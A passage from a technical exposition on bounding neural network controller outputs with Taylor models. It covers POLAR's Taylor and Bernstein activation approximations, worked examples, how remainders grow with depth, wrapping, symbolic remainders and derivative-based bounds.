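1. **Affine map.** It multiplies the Taylor models by the layer's weights and adds the biases. The polynomials combine exactly, and the remainders combine by interval arithmetic.
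2. **Input range.** For each neuron it bounds the resulting polynomial, adds the remainder, and obtains an interval [a, b] that contains every input the neuron can receive.
3. **Activation polynomial.** It finds a polynomial p_σ that stays close to the activation function σ on [a, b].
4. **Error bound.** It computes an interval I_σ such that σ(s) lies in p_σ(s) + I_σ for every s in [a, b].
5. **Composition.** It substitutes the neuron's own Taylor model for s in p_σ, using the addition and multiplication rules, and adds I_σ.

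The result is a Taylor model of the neuron's output in the original variables z₁, z₂, …, and this model becomes an input to the next layer. The procedure is sound because each step encloses every value that can occur. The neuron's true input lies in [a, b], the activation bound holds everywhere on [a, b], and the arithmetic rules keep every possible value.

Steps 3 and 4 involve a function of one variable, no matter how many observations the network takes, so POLAR has to approximate one curve over one interval for each neuron.

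The remainder is the weak part of this scheme because it is an ordinary interval, which doesn't record how the error depends on the inputs. If the same error reaches two neurons, the program treats it as two unrelated errors from then on. POLAR can reduce this problem by storing remainders together with the matrices that act on them (symbolic remainders).

### Taylor polynomials for smooth activations

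For a smooth activation such as tanh, the program can expand σ around the centre c of [a, b]:

p_σ(s) = σ(c) + σ′(c)·(s − c) + … + σ⁽ᵏ⁾(c)/k! · (s − c)ᵏ.

Lagrange's form of the remainder gives the error exactly, as

σ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(ξ)/(k+1)! · (s − c)ᵏ⁺¹

for some ξ between c and s. The value of ξ is unknown, but an interval that bounds the derivative over all of [a, b] covers every possibility. At order 3 this bound contains the fourth power of the distance from the centre, so halving the neuron's input range cuts it by a factor of at least 16.

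For tanh at order 3 and c = 0, the polynomial is s − s³/3. With t = tanh(s), the fourth derivative is 8t(1 − t²)(2 − 3t²).

### A two-layer network worked by hand

As an example, we use the network y = tanh(2·tanh(x)), which has one neuron in each layer. The reading is s = 0 and the error bound is ε = 0.2, so x lies between −0.2 and 0.2. We could write x as 0.2·z, but keeping x as the variable is simpler. We round the remainders below outwards in the last digit.

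**First layer.** The weight is 1 and the bias is 0, so the neuron's input is x, with range [−0.2, 0.2]. On this range the fourth derivative of tanh never exceeds 2.858 in size. The Lagrange bound is 2.858/24 × 0.2⁴ = 0.000191, so

tanh(x) ∈ x − x³/3 ± 0.000191.

The largest true error is 0.000042, less than a quarter of the bound.

**Second affine map.** Doubling gives the second neuron's input, s = q + J, where

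q = 2x − (2/3)x³ and J = ±0.000382.

For the second input range, the term 2x lies within ±0.4 and the cubic term within ±0.005334. Adding J gives ±0.405716, which rounds outward to ±0.4058. The true range is about ±0.3948. The computed range is wider because interval evaluation treats x and x³ as unrelated, which is the dependency problem again on a smaller scale.

**Second activation.** On [−0.4058, 0.4058] the fourth derivative stays below 4.081, so the bound is 4.081/24 × 0.4058⁴ = 0.004612, and

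tanh(s) ∈ s − s³/3 ± 0.004612.

The input range has roughly doubled since the first layer, and the error bound has grown 24-fold.

**Composition.** The program now has to compute s³ from s = q + J. Squaring q gives 4x² − (8/3)x⁴ + (4/9)x⁶. Order 3 keeps only 4x², and the other two terms lie in [−0.004267, 0.000029]. The parts that involve J add at most 2 × 0.405334 × 0.000382 + 0.000382², or 0.000310. Hence

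s² ∈ 4x² + [−0.004577, 0.000339].

Multiplying by s gives 4x²·q = 8x³ − (8/3)x⁵, of which order 3 keeps 8x³. The remainder of s³ has four parts:

| Part of the product rule | Size |
|---|---|
| Remainder of s² times the range of q: 0.004577 × 0.405334 | 0.001856 |
| Range of 4x² times J: 0.16 × 0.000382 | 0.000062 |
| Remainder of s² times J | 0.000002 |
| Truncated term: (8/3) × 0.2⁵ | 0.000854 |
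| Total | 0.002774 |

Finally, s − s³/3 has the polynomial 2x − (2/3)x³ − (8/3)x³ = 2x − (10/3)x³. Its remainder is 0.000382 from s, plus a third of 0.002774 (0.000925) from the cube, plus the activation's own 0.004612. The Taylor model of the whole network is

y ∈ 2x − (10/3)x³ ± 0.005919.

At x = 0.2 the polynomial equals 0.3733 and the network's output is 0.3754, so the actual error there is 0.0021. About 78% of the remainder comes from the Lagrange bound in the second layer.

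As a range, this result is disappointing. The Taylor model bounds y to ±0.3793, while the true range is ±0.3755, and plain interval arithmetic finds the true range at once because tanh always increases. The extra work pays off only when the output meets the input again. Suppose x is a robot's sideways drift from a line in metres, and the controller moves the robot back by y/2. The new drift is x − y/2. With the Taylor model, x cancels and leaves

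(5/3)x³ ± 0.00296,

which is at most 0.0163 metres in size. With intervals, the calculation is [−0.2, 0.2] − [−0.1878, 0.1878], which allows a drift of 0.3878 metres. By the interval bound the correction might nearly double the drift. In truth it leaves at most 0.0123.

Dutta and colleagues found the same effect on a trained controller with 300 neurons, which steadies a mechanical system with four state variables. Their comparison method used Sherlock, a tool that finds a network's output range with a mixed-integer solver and local search. The method's enclosure grew beyond tolerance after two control steps. When they replaced the output range with a polynomial and an error interval, the calculation continued past 20 steps. Sherlock's ranges are tight, so the enclosure grew mostly because the method discarded the link between state and action, and a tighter range would not have fixed this.

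### Bernstein polynomials for activations with kinks

A Taylor polynomial needs derivatives, and ReLU has none at zero. POLAR's other option is a Bernstein polynomial, which uses only the activation's values at k + 1 evenly spaced points of [a, b]:

p(s) = Σ σ(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · uⁱ(1 − u)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, with u = (s − a)/(b − a),

where i runs from 0 to k and C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. At every s this is a weighted average of the sampled values, with weights that add up to 1. The function only has to be continuous.

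To bound the error, POLAR divides [a, b] into m equal cells and measures the gap between p and σ at the centre of each. It then adds an allowance for the points in between. If L is a Lipschitz constant of σ, meaning that σ never changes by more than L times the change in its input, then the bound is

largest gap at a cell centre + L·(b − a)/m.

The allowance is sufficient because every point lies within half a cell of some centre. Moving that far changes σ by at most L(b − a)/(2m), and it changes the Bernstein polynomial by at most the same amount because the polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant as σ. The samples are easy to compute because they lie along one neuron's input range. Together with the allowance, they give a proof, which sampling alone would not.

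Taylor approximation is the better choice for the second neuron of the worked example. Its full Lagrange error bound is 0.0046, while an order-3 Bernstein polynomial differs from tanh by up to 0.0061 before any allowance. POLAR computes both approximations for each activation and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after composition.

The choice between approximations is made after composition because the one with the smaller error can end up with the larger remainder. Huang and colleagues show this with two cubic approximations of the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The first has the tighter error interval, [−0.0000793, 0.000192] against ±0.000242. For an input Taylor model with remainder ±0.1, they report final remainders of [−0.0466, 0.0477] for the first and ±0.0253 for the second. The figure for the first looks like a mistake. Applying the product rule to their printed polynomials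 gives about ±0.0257 and ±0.0252, so the first remainder is still larger, but only slightly. Most of the difference comes from the cubic terms, whose coefficients are 0.02083 and 0.004583 in size.

Huang and colleagues' experiments give better evidence that the choice of polynomial matters. They tested a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid network of three 64-neuron layers, starting from a box of radius 0.1. With Taylor approximations of order 2 alone, the analysis failed to complete 50 control steps. When POLAR could choose between Taylor and Bernstein polynomials, it used Bernstein for 9.68% of the activations and completed all 50 steps. For narrow input ranges, they found the two polynomials about equally accurate, but the Lagrange error bound for Taylor was tighter than the sampled bound for Bernstein.

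### The exact error for ReLU

ReLU allows a much better error bound than sampling provides. Stable neurons need no approximation. For unstable neurons, the bound relies on ReLU being convex. A Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never falls below the function, so the error is one-sided.

The gap between the polynomial p and ReLU is largest at zero. The two are equal at both ends of the range, and the polynomial's slope always lies between 0 and 1. To the left of zero, ReLU is flat and the polynomial never falls, so the gap cannot shrink as s increases toward zero. To the right, ReLU rises with slope 1 and the polynomial rises no faster, so the gap cannot grow as s increases. Since ReLU(0) = 0, the largest error is p(0).

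On [−1, 1], with u = (x + 1)/2, the polynomials are short enough to derive by hand:

- **Order 1** uses the values 0 and 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, so p = u, and p(0) = 1/2.
- **Order 2** adds the value 0 at x = 0. Only the last term survives, so p = u², and p(0) = 1/4.
- **Order 3** uses 0, 0, 1/3 and 1. This gives p = (1/3)·3u²(1 − u) + u³, which simplifies to u² again, so p(0) is still 1/4.
- **Order 4** uses 0, 0, 0, 1/2 and 1. This gives p = (1/2)·4u³(1 − u) + u⁴ = 2u³ − u⁴, and p(0) = 2/8 − 1/16 = 3/16.

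ReLU therefore lies between p − p(0) and p. A symmetric remainder around p would need the radius p(0), and its upper half would contain nothing. Shifting the polynomial down by half the error centres the band and halves the radius:

ReLU(x) ∈ p(x) − p(0)/2 ± p(0)/2.

At order 2 this is (x + 1)²/4 − 0.125 ± 0.125. The general sampling method would give a radius of 0.4025 with 10 cells and 0.265 with 100, and no number of cells would bring the radius below 0.25.

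| Order | Largest error p(0) | Radius after centring | Bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), x in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | ±0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | ±0.25 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.09375 | ±0.1875 |

The last column gives results for the earlier example, in which linear bounds and zonotopes could do no better than ±0.5. The two polynomials cancel, leaving only the remainders. From order 2 onwards, the result is tighter than the best convex relaxation of each neuron on its own. The convex relaxation barrier does not apply here because a band around a curve is not convex.

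The error p(0) shrinks slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the order, and is still 0.098 at order 16. The band also includes negative values, which ReLU never outputs. At order 2, it extends down to −0.25.

Wang and colleagues tested the exact bound in POLAR-Express, the successor to POLAR, on a three-variable system whose ReLU network has three layers of 100 neurons. It tightened the enclosures and cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

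### Fitting one polynomial to the whole network

Earlier methods ignored the layers and fitted a single polynomial to the network's input-output behaviour. The version of Sherlock that Dutta and colleagues built in 2019 runs the network on sampled inputs and fits a polynomial by regression. Bounding the polynomial's error at inputs that were not sampled is harder. Sherlock approximates the polynomial by linear pieces, then uses a mixed-integer program to find the largest difference between those pieces and the ReLU network. It adds this difference to the error of the piecewise-linear approximation to get the final error interval.

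For the 300-neuron controller, on a box 0.1 wide in each of the four inputs, the fitted polynomial is

0.62 + 1.01x₀ + 0.54x₁ − 0.69x₂ − 2.1x₃

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The error is at most 0.0178. On that box the linear terms make the output vary by about 0.43, and the remainder is 0.036 wide, so the polynomial accounts for most of the controller's behaviour with what is nearly a straight-line formula.

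*ReachNN*, which several of POLAR's developers had written two years earlier, handles other activations too. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, build a Bernstein polynomial in all the inputs at once from the network's values on a grid. They give a ready-made error formula, but it is very loose. With degree 1 in every input and equal ranges, it is no better than the Lipschitz bound for replacing the whole network by its value at the centre of the box. They therefore prefer a sampled bound like the one for single neurons, with a grid over the whole input box. For m inputs, each with a range of width w, and an allowance of δ, the grid needs

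L·w·√m/δ

cells along every input, rounded up. Suppose L = 1, w = 0.02 and δ = 0.01. Two inputs need 3 cells each, or 9 samples. Four inputs need 4 each, or 256. The 25 observations of the lidar policy need 10 each, which makes 10²⁵ samples.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ReachNN may be too slow for networks with many inputs, and it was already slow on small ones. It took 3,184 seconds on one two-input ReLU benchmark, while Sherlock took 41. On a four-input sigmoid benchmark in the POLAR experiments, POLAR took 30 seconds and a GPU-accelerated version of ReachNN took 13,350, although the ReachNN version ran on a different machine because it had run out of memory on the first.

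The POLAR paper concludes that end-to-end fitting does not extend beyond a few input dimensions. This is fair for ReachNN but slightly too strong for Sherlock, which does not need a full grid. Dutta and colleagues applied Sherlock to a quadrotor model with 17 state variables. However, they started from a box at most 0.01 wide in each dimension, and they list large initial sets as a limitation because these need higher-degree polynomials or larger error intervals. Sherlock also has to solve a mixed-integer program over the network's neurons at every control step, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

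POLAR has to multiply polynomials whose variables are all the uncertain observations, and pass each layer's remainder on to the next. It doesn't need a grid over the inputs or a mixed-integer solver.

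## How the approximation error grows from layer to layer

In the two-layer example, the first neuron left an error of 0.000191, the second layer's weight of 2 doubled it to 0.000382, and the second activation added a new error of 0.004612. A deeper network repeats these steps at every layer. The size of the final error depends largely on how much each layer multiplies the error it receives.

### The remainder recursion

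Take a network with one neuron per layer, and let rᵢ be the radius of the remainder after layer i. If the layer's weight is wᵢ, the activation's slope is at most sᵢ and the activation's own approximation error is eᵢ, then

rᵢ = gᵢ·rᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ, where gᵢ = sᵢ·|wᵢ|.

The weight enters as an absolute value because the remainder is an interval around zero, and multiplying it by −2 widens it as much as multiplying it by 2. Applying the formula to M layers in a row gives

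r_M = e_M + g_M·e_{M−1} + g_M·g_{M−1}·e_{M−2} + … + g_M⋯g₁·r₀.

An error from the first layer passes through every later growth factor, while an error from the last layer passes through none. If every layer has the same g and e, and the input has no remainder, the total is e·(1 + g + g² + … + g^{M−1}). For g below 1 this never exceeds e/(1 − g), however deep the network is. For g equal to 1 it is M·e, which grows linearly. For g above 1 it grows geometrically. With e = 0.001, the totals are as follows:

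| Growth factor per layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.113 | 6.65 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 1.02 | 1,049 |

In a layer with many neurons, r and e become lists of numbers, and |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. If all of a neuron's inputs have equal remainders, its growth factor is its slope times the sum of its absolute weights. This sum can be large even when each weight is small. For example, 26 weights of size 0.1 add up to 2.6. A common scale for keeping signals at about the same size from layer to layer is 1/√26, or about 0.196, and 26 weights of that size add up to 5.1.

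The slope sᵢ can exceed 1 even though the slope of tanh never does, because Taylor model arithmetic handles the terms of s − s³/3 separately and adds up their errors without accounting for the partial cancellation of their slopes. If the polynomial part of the neuron's input stays within ±B, a small incoming remainder grows by a factor of up to about 1 + B². In the worked example, B was 0.405, so the factor was 1.16.

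Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0*, work out the remainder of one sigmoid neuron for a second-order polynomial. Verisig 2.0 is a verifier for closed-loop systems whose networks use sigmoid or tanh. If the neuron's input is p + J and the program expands the sigmoid around a, the remainder is

σ′(a)·J + σ″(a)·(p − a)·J + ½·σ″(a)·J² + I_σ.

The printed version omits a factor of ½ in the quadratic part, which doesn't affect the argument. The first two terms are proportional to the incoming remainder J, and I_σ is the new activation error. The J² term hardly matters while J is small, but it exceeds the first two terms once J is large.

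The recursion also explains why, in the earlier sigmoid example, the polynomial with the tighter error interval gave the looser composition. The error entering the neuron was about 0.025, roughly a hundred times the activation errors, so slightly reducing its multiplier helped more than using a more accurate activation polynomial.

Linear bounds behave similarly. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, considers ReLU networks with d neurons in every layer, zero biases and every weight equal to 1/dᵖ. The weights into a neuron add up to d^(1−p). When p > 1, this sum is below 1, and Tang proves that the error of the bounds shrinks to zero with depth. When p < 1, the sum is above 1, and the error, averaged over random inputs, grows without limit with depth if the input errors are large enough.

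The remainder can grow in this way without any loss of precision, because precision depends on the size of the error relative to the range of the network's real outputs. An error of 1 metre per second makes the bounds useless for a policy whose real outputs vary by 0.1, but is harmless if they vary by 100. All the weights in Tang's networks are positive, so after the first layer every ReLU is stable and the network's real response to an input error grows or shrinks by the same factor as the bounds. Precision gets worse when the remainder grows faster than the real response, which can happen in two ways.

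### How a wider remainder increases the next activation error

The recursion uses a fixed eᵢ, but this error depends on the range of inputs the neuron can receive, which includes the incoming remainder. A wider remainder therefore makes the next activation error larger, which widens the remainder further.

For tanh at order 3, the Lagrange bound on an input range of ±R around zero is at most 4.086/24 · R⁴, because the fourth derivative of tanh never exceeds 4.086 in size. Suppose that the polynomial part of every neuron's input has a range of ±0.6 and that the growth factor is exactly 1. Without the feedback, each layer would add 0.022 and the remainder would grow linearly. With it, R is 0.6 plus the remainder so far:

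| Layer | New activation error | Total remainder | Total without the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| 8 | 0.106 | 0.394 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.868 | 0.221 |
| 12 | 4.44 | 6.10 | 0.265 |

The two totals stay close for several layers, and then the remainder grows rapidly. By layer 12 it is ±6.1, although tanh's output always lies between −1 and 1. A program can use that known range instead, but this discards the polynomial's link between inputs and outputs and reduces the calculation to plain interval analysis.

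Starting with a range of ±0.3 instead of ±0.6 leaves a remainder of only 0.018 after 12 layers. Halving the range reduces the final remainder more than 300-fold, although it reduces the first layer's error only 16-fold. A small change in sensor error or weight size can therefore decide whether the analysis succeeds. This fits a result in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), which compares verifiers on tanh controllers whose initial weights were small. Both Verisig 2.0 and POLAR kept their over-approximation error small on larger networks of this kind. (A later section covers training methods that limit the size of the weights.)

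### The wrapping effect

The recursion also loses precision because it takes the absolute value of each weight, which discards the weight's sign and therefore any cancellation between layers.

Suppose a layer rotates a square with corners at (±1, ±1) by 45 degrees. The rotated square stands on one corner. Since the rows of the rotation matrix are (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707), the smallest upright box around it has a half-width of 0.707 + 0.707 ≈ √2. If the program keeps only this box, the next 45-degree rotation turns the whole box, including the four corner regions that no real point occupies, and the new box has a half-width of 2. But the original square has now turned by 90 degrees and fits exactly into a box of half-width 1.

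After eight rotations the square is back in its original position, so the eight layers together leave every input unchanged. The computed box, however, has a half-width of (√2)⁸ = 16 and covers 256 times the square's area.

The loss is larger in wider layers. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses networks in which each layer applies a random rotation or reflection in n dimensions. These maps preserve lengths, and the paper considers them because they resemble a natural way to initialise a deep network. Each boxing multiplies the half-width by about √(2n/π), so boxing after every layer compounds this factor, while boxing only at the end applies it once. With 26 neurons per layer, the factor is about 4.1. After four layers, a half-width of 1 grows to about 274 with repeated boxing, compared with 4.1 for the tightest possible box.

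Networks with ordinary random weights show the same pattern. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports that under Xavier initialisation, a standard way to choose starting weights, interval bounds widen by a factor of ¼√n in a layer with n inputs, which is 2 for 64 inputs and about 45 for 32,768. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the true width of the output box with the computed width for random networks without activation functions. With two layers and 500 neurons between them, the true box is about 5.6% as wide as the computed one. The proven upper limit on this ratio falls exponentially with depth, to about 0.3% for four layers with at least 500 neurons between successive layers.

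Making all the initial weights smaller shrinks the true box and the computed box together, so it does not improve this ratio. Smaller weights do help a Taylor model, because they narrow the input ranges of the activations and so reduce the errors that each layer adds.

Those figures are for plain intervals in untrained networks. In a Taylor model, the affine maps act on the polynomial exactly, so the polynomial doesn't wrap, but the remainder does because basic Taylor model arithmetic carries it through each layer as a box. A 274-fold increase matters little if the remainder starts at a millionth of the polynomial's range, but if it starts at one percent, it ends up wider than that range.

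### Symbolic remainders

Multiplying the eight rotation matrices together before computing any bounding box avoids the approximation error. Their product is the identity, so the original square keeps its half-width of 1.

POLAR does this for the linear part of every layer. Let Aᵢ be the layer's weight matrix multiplied by the linear coefficients of its activation polynomials, and let Jᵢ be the interval of new errors from layer i. Instead of computing AᵢJᵢ₋₁ as a box, the program stores the interval and the matrix separately. After M layers the remainder is

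J_M + A_M·J_{M−1} + (A_M·A_{M−1})·J_{M−2} + … + (A_M⋯A₁)·I₁,

where I₁ is the remainder that came with the network's input. The program multiplies the matrices in each bracket first and takes absolute values only when it needs a box. The earlier recursion takes absolute values at every layer, which can never give a smaller result.

Suppose each of the eight rotations also adds a new error of ±e to both coordinates. Boxing after every layer gives a total error of 36.2·e. With symbolic remainders, the total is 9.7·e, because each error contributes e if an even number of rotations follow it and √2·e if an odd number do. The total still grows with depth because each layer adds a new error.

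Symbolic remainders also allow an error that reaches two neurons to cancel in the next layer. If an error of ±0.01 enters two neurons with slope 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, ordinary remainders give ±0.02. With symbolic remainders, the stored matrices multiply to (1, −1)·(1, 1)ᵀ = 0, so the error cancels exactly. Zonotopes allow the same cancellation by giving every new error its own unknown. Linear bounds allow it through their backward calculation, and in Tang's formula each layer's error is multiplied by the absolute value of a matrix product rather than by a product of absolute values.

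The method cannot remove errors that come from the nonlinear part of an activation. Matrices describe only linear maps, so the program must turn the stored remainder into a box before it can evaluate a squared or cubed term. The results go into the new interval Jᵢ, along with the truncated high-degree terms and the activation's approximation error. For the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the order-2 bound was ±0.25, and symbolic remainders do not tighten it. Each of the two neurons adds a separate error of ±0.125, and the stored matrices do not record that the two errors are always equal.

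The program uses the total remainder to find each neuron's input range, so a smaller linear part still reduces new errors indirectly, by narrowing these ranges. However, the program must update the matrices for all earlier layers at each new layer, and this extra work grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Preconditioning and shrink wrapping

Verisig 2.0 reduces wrapping by changing coordinates, a technique known as preconditioning. At each layer it separates the Taylor models of the neurons' inputs into constant terms c, linear terms M, higher-degree terms N and the remainder I. It then factors M into a product QR, where Q is a rotation or reflection and R is triangular. This splits the Taylor model into two parts:

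input = c + Q·y, with y = R·x + Qᵀ·N + Qᵀ·I.

The program computes the activations on the first part, which has no remainder and whose axes match the set's orientation. It then substitutes the second part to return to the original variables x. The rotation comes from the linear terms because they usually contribute most to the overestimate once every variable ranges from −1 to 1. Krukowski and colleagues credit Lohner's 1992 work on differential equations with the idea of carrying a coordinate system along with a set.

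Preconditioning adds its own error, because Qᵀ·I is a rotated box that the program must enclose in another box. Preconditioning helps when the error from boxing a tilted polynomial is greater than the error from rotating a small remainder. A symbolic remainder avoids the rotation error for the linear part by keeping the original interval.

When the remainder is large, Verisig 2.0 uses shrink wrapping, which replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder. Suppose a quantity is 0.2·z ± 0.05, with z between −1 and 1. Its range is ±0.25, so the program can replace it with 0.25·z′, where z′ is a new variable between −1 and 1. If a later calculation subtracts the quantity from itself, the new form gives 0 instead of the ±0.1 that the old form would give.

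The disadvantage is that z′ has no connection to z, so the program no longer records how the quantity depended on the original inputs. Ivanov and colleagues note that doing this too often adds error, and their program does it only when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the total range. They apply it to the state of the moving system for proofs over long periods, so it does not limit how much the error grows within a single pass through a deep network.

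The experiments suggest that the new version is more precise than the original Verisig. It verified a tanh controller with three layers of 100 neurons for which the original returned "unknown". The two programs have other differences besides preconditioning, so the comparison doesn't show how much preconditioning contributed to the improvement.

Preconditioning was not enough on a harder problem, the 12-state quadrotor from the POLAR paper. When Huang and colleagues ran Verisig 2.0 on it, the remainders of the network's outputs had reached 10¹⁵ by the fourth control step. POLAR completed all 50 steps.

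### POLAR's ablation on the quadrotor

The POLAR paper also includes an ablation, an experiment that switches parts of a method on and off to see what each contributes. Huang and colleagues measured the width of one state variable's remainder after 50 control steps, with and without symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials. The table shows some of their results in thousandths, with a dash where the analysis failed.

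| Input radius | Order | Taylor only | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 2 | – | 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | – | – | 37 |

At radius 0.1 and order 3, symbolic remainders alone cut the width about eightfold, from 0.0018 to 0.00022. They also cut the running time from 352 to 287 seconds, despite the extra matrix products. Huang and colleagues attribute this speedup to the smaller sets the program has to follow. Bernstein polynomials made little difference in that case. With symbolic remainders, the program used them for no activations, compared with 6.85% without symbolic remainders. The remainders were already small, so the activations had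 narrow input ranges, where the Taylor error bound is tighter.

At radius 0.4, only the full method at order 4 succeeded, with a width of 0.037, compared with 0.00081 at radius 0.2. Successive doublings of the radius at order 4 multiplied the width by about 3, 4 and 46. An order-4 Taylor error bound grows with the fifth power of the input range, so one doubling should multiply a single activation's error by about 32. The 46-fold increase is what we would expect if wider remainders feed back into the activation errors, but we cannot confirm this from the experiment because the measured width also includes the error from 50 steps of simulated motion.

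Raising the order helps less once symbolic remainders are used. With both techniques at radius 0.1, going from order 2 to order 3 cut the width by a factor of five, but going to order 4 reduced it only from 0.00022 to 0.00019.

The ablation varies the input radius and the order on a single network with three hidden layers. Handling remainders better makes a large difference for that network, but the ablation does not measure how the remainder would grow in a network with six or ten hidden layers.

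### Tests that vary depth

In a separate test on the same quadrotor, Huang and colleagues used networks with two to five layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer. POLAR proved in every case that the quadrotor reaches its target after 50 steps. This is encouraging, but the test used an input radius of 0.05. At that radius, the three-layer network in the ablation had a remainder of at most 0.00012 with both techniques. The remainder could have grown many times over between two and five layers without affecting the proof, and they plot only running times, not widths.

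*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) has a more suitable design. It uses 100 random networks at each depth from one to five hidden layers, with the number of inputs and outputs fixed, to study a method based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Running POLAR on such a collection and recording the remainder at each depth would test the recursion directly. Random networks would still be an imperfect guide to a trained policy, whose weights may be larger or cancel one another more often.

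The argument that Taylor models lose precision with depth is therefore based mainly on arithmetic. The arithmetic describes exactly how the error grows, but the growth factor depends on the trained weights. An engineer can compute this factor for a particular policy by recording the remainder after each layer.

### Bounding the derivatives of the whole network

Another approach avoids passing remainders through the layers. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, expand the entire network f around the centre c of the input set:

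f(c + δ) = f(c) + ∇f(c)·δ ± ½·γ·‖δ‖².

‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the input change δ. The gradient ∇f(c) lists the network's slopes at the centre, and standard software computes it directly. γ is an upper bound on the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, across the input set. The network must have smooth activations such as tanh, which rules out ReLU.

This formula does not box a remainder between layers, and its polynomial matches the network's value and slope at the centre. Sharifi and Fazlyab argue that this can in principle reduce wrapping. The program still has to compute γ from the layers, which is now the hard part.

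The simplest way to bound a deep network's derivatives is to multiply the largest stretching factors of its layers. Rotations don't increase this bound, because their stretching factor is 1. But this method treats every layer as if it stretched the same direction, so the bound can be too large. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers cancel and the network stretches nothing, yet the product of their largest stretching factors is 2 × 2 = 4.

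Sharifi and Fazlyab reduce this loss by splitting each activation into a straight line and a leftover nonlinear part. They multiply the weight matrices exactly for the straight-line part and use products of stretching factors only for the rest. For the two layers just described, with an activation like tanh between them, the bound falls from 4 to 2.5, while the true value is 1. Symbolic remainders also work by multiplying matrices before taking their sizes.

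The paper's experiments show how much these layer-by-layer losses matter. They used a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, and split the input set into pieces until the computed bound was within 0.01 of the true maximum. Multiplying stretching factors required 1.67 million pieces. The paper's improved bound required 0.93 million, and a bound based on semidefinite programming, which takes more computation, required 0.46 million. The network and the form of the Taylor expansion were the same each time, so the reduction came from combining the layers more accurately.

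Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, add the Hessian at the centre to the polynomial. The remainder becomes

(L/6)·‖δ‖³,

where L limits how quickly the Hessian can change. Halving the input range now cuts the remainder eightfold instead of fourfold.

Their main theorem computes L one layer at a time, and part of the computation closely resembles the remainder recursion. It multiplies the previous layer's values of L by the absolute weights and the activation's largest slope, adds them up, and then adds new terms for the current layer. One new term contains the cube of the combined stretching factor of all earlier layers. If each layer stretches by a factor of 2, that cube grows eightfold per layer. The cubic remainder therefore helps only while the stretched input range is still small.

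Applying the theorem to the earlier network tanh(2·tanh(x)), with x between −0.2 and 0.2, gives L = 27.1, but the network's third derivative never exceeds 20 in absolute value on that range. The bound is loose because the theorem adds up the largest possible values of terms that peak at different inputs. The resulting enclosure is 2x ± 0.0362. Passing an order-2 Taylor model through the two layers gives the tighter enclosure 2x ± 0.0276. An end-to-end bound is therefore not always more precise, although this network has one neuron per layer, so wrapping cannot occur and the end-to-end method's main advantage does not apply.

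The cubic remainder also grows with the number of inputs. These methods measure an input change by its Euclidean length, which is at most ε√n when each of n observations can be off by up to ε. For 25 observations and ε = 0.01, the maximum length is 0.05, five times the maximum for one observation, so the cubic remainder is 125 times as large for the same L.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method against the first-order one on a quadrotor controller of the same size, with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. At a tolerance of 0.01, the second-order bound cut the number of pieces from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a tolerance of 0.001, it cut the pieces from 1.6 million to 435,000, but the times were nearly equal, at 555 and 531 seconds. The better bound reduced the need for splitting, but the test used only one network depth.

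Sharifi and Fazlyab varied depth, using three randomly initialised tanh networks with one, two and three hidden layers. Their program split the input until it met a fixed tolerance, so looser bounds would lengthen the running time. It took 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer, 1.9 with two and 47.5 with three. Part of that increase comes from computing the bounds for more layers, and one network per depth is a small sample. Still, a 950-fold increase from two extra layers suggests that looseness still accumulates when the expansion covers the whole network, and that the program compensates by splitting the input more often.

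## What the polynomial computation costs as networks grow

A verifier's running time depends on the arithmetic in a single pass through the network and on the extra work that a loose result causes, such as splitting the input or raising the order. Sharifi and Fazlyab measured a 950-fold increase between one and three hidden layers, which includes both. Counting the multiplications in a single pass helps to separate them.

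### How many terms a polynomial has

A polynomial of order 3 in two variables can contain 1, x, y, x², xy, y², x³, x²y, xy² and y³, which makes ten terms. A dense polynomial, meaning one that uses every term it is allowed, has

C(n + k, k) = (n + 1)(n + 2)⋯(n + k)/k!

terms for n variables and order k.

| Variables | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
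| 6 | 7 | 28 | 84 | 210 |
| 12 | 13 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 |
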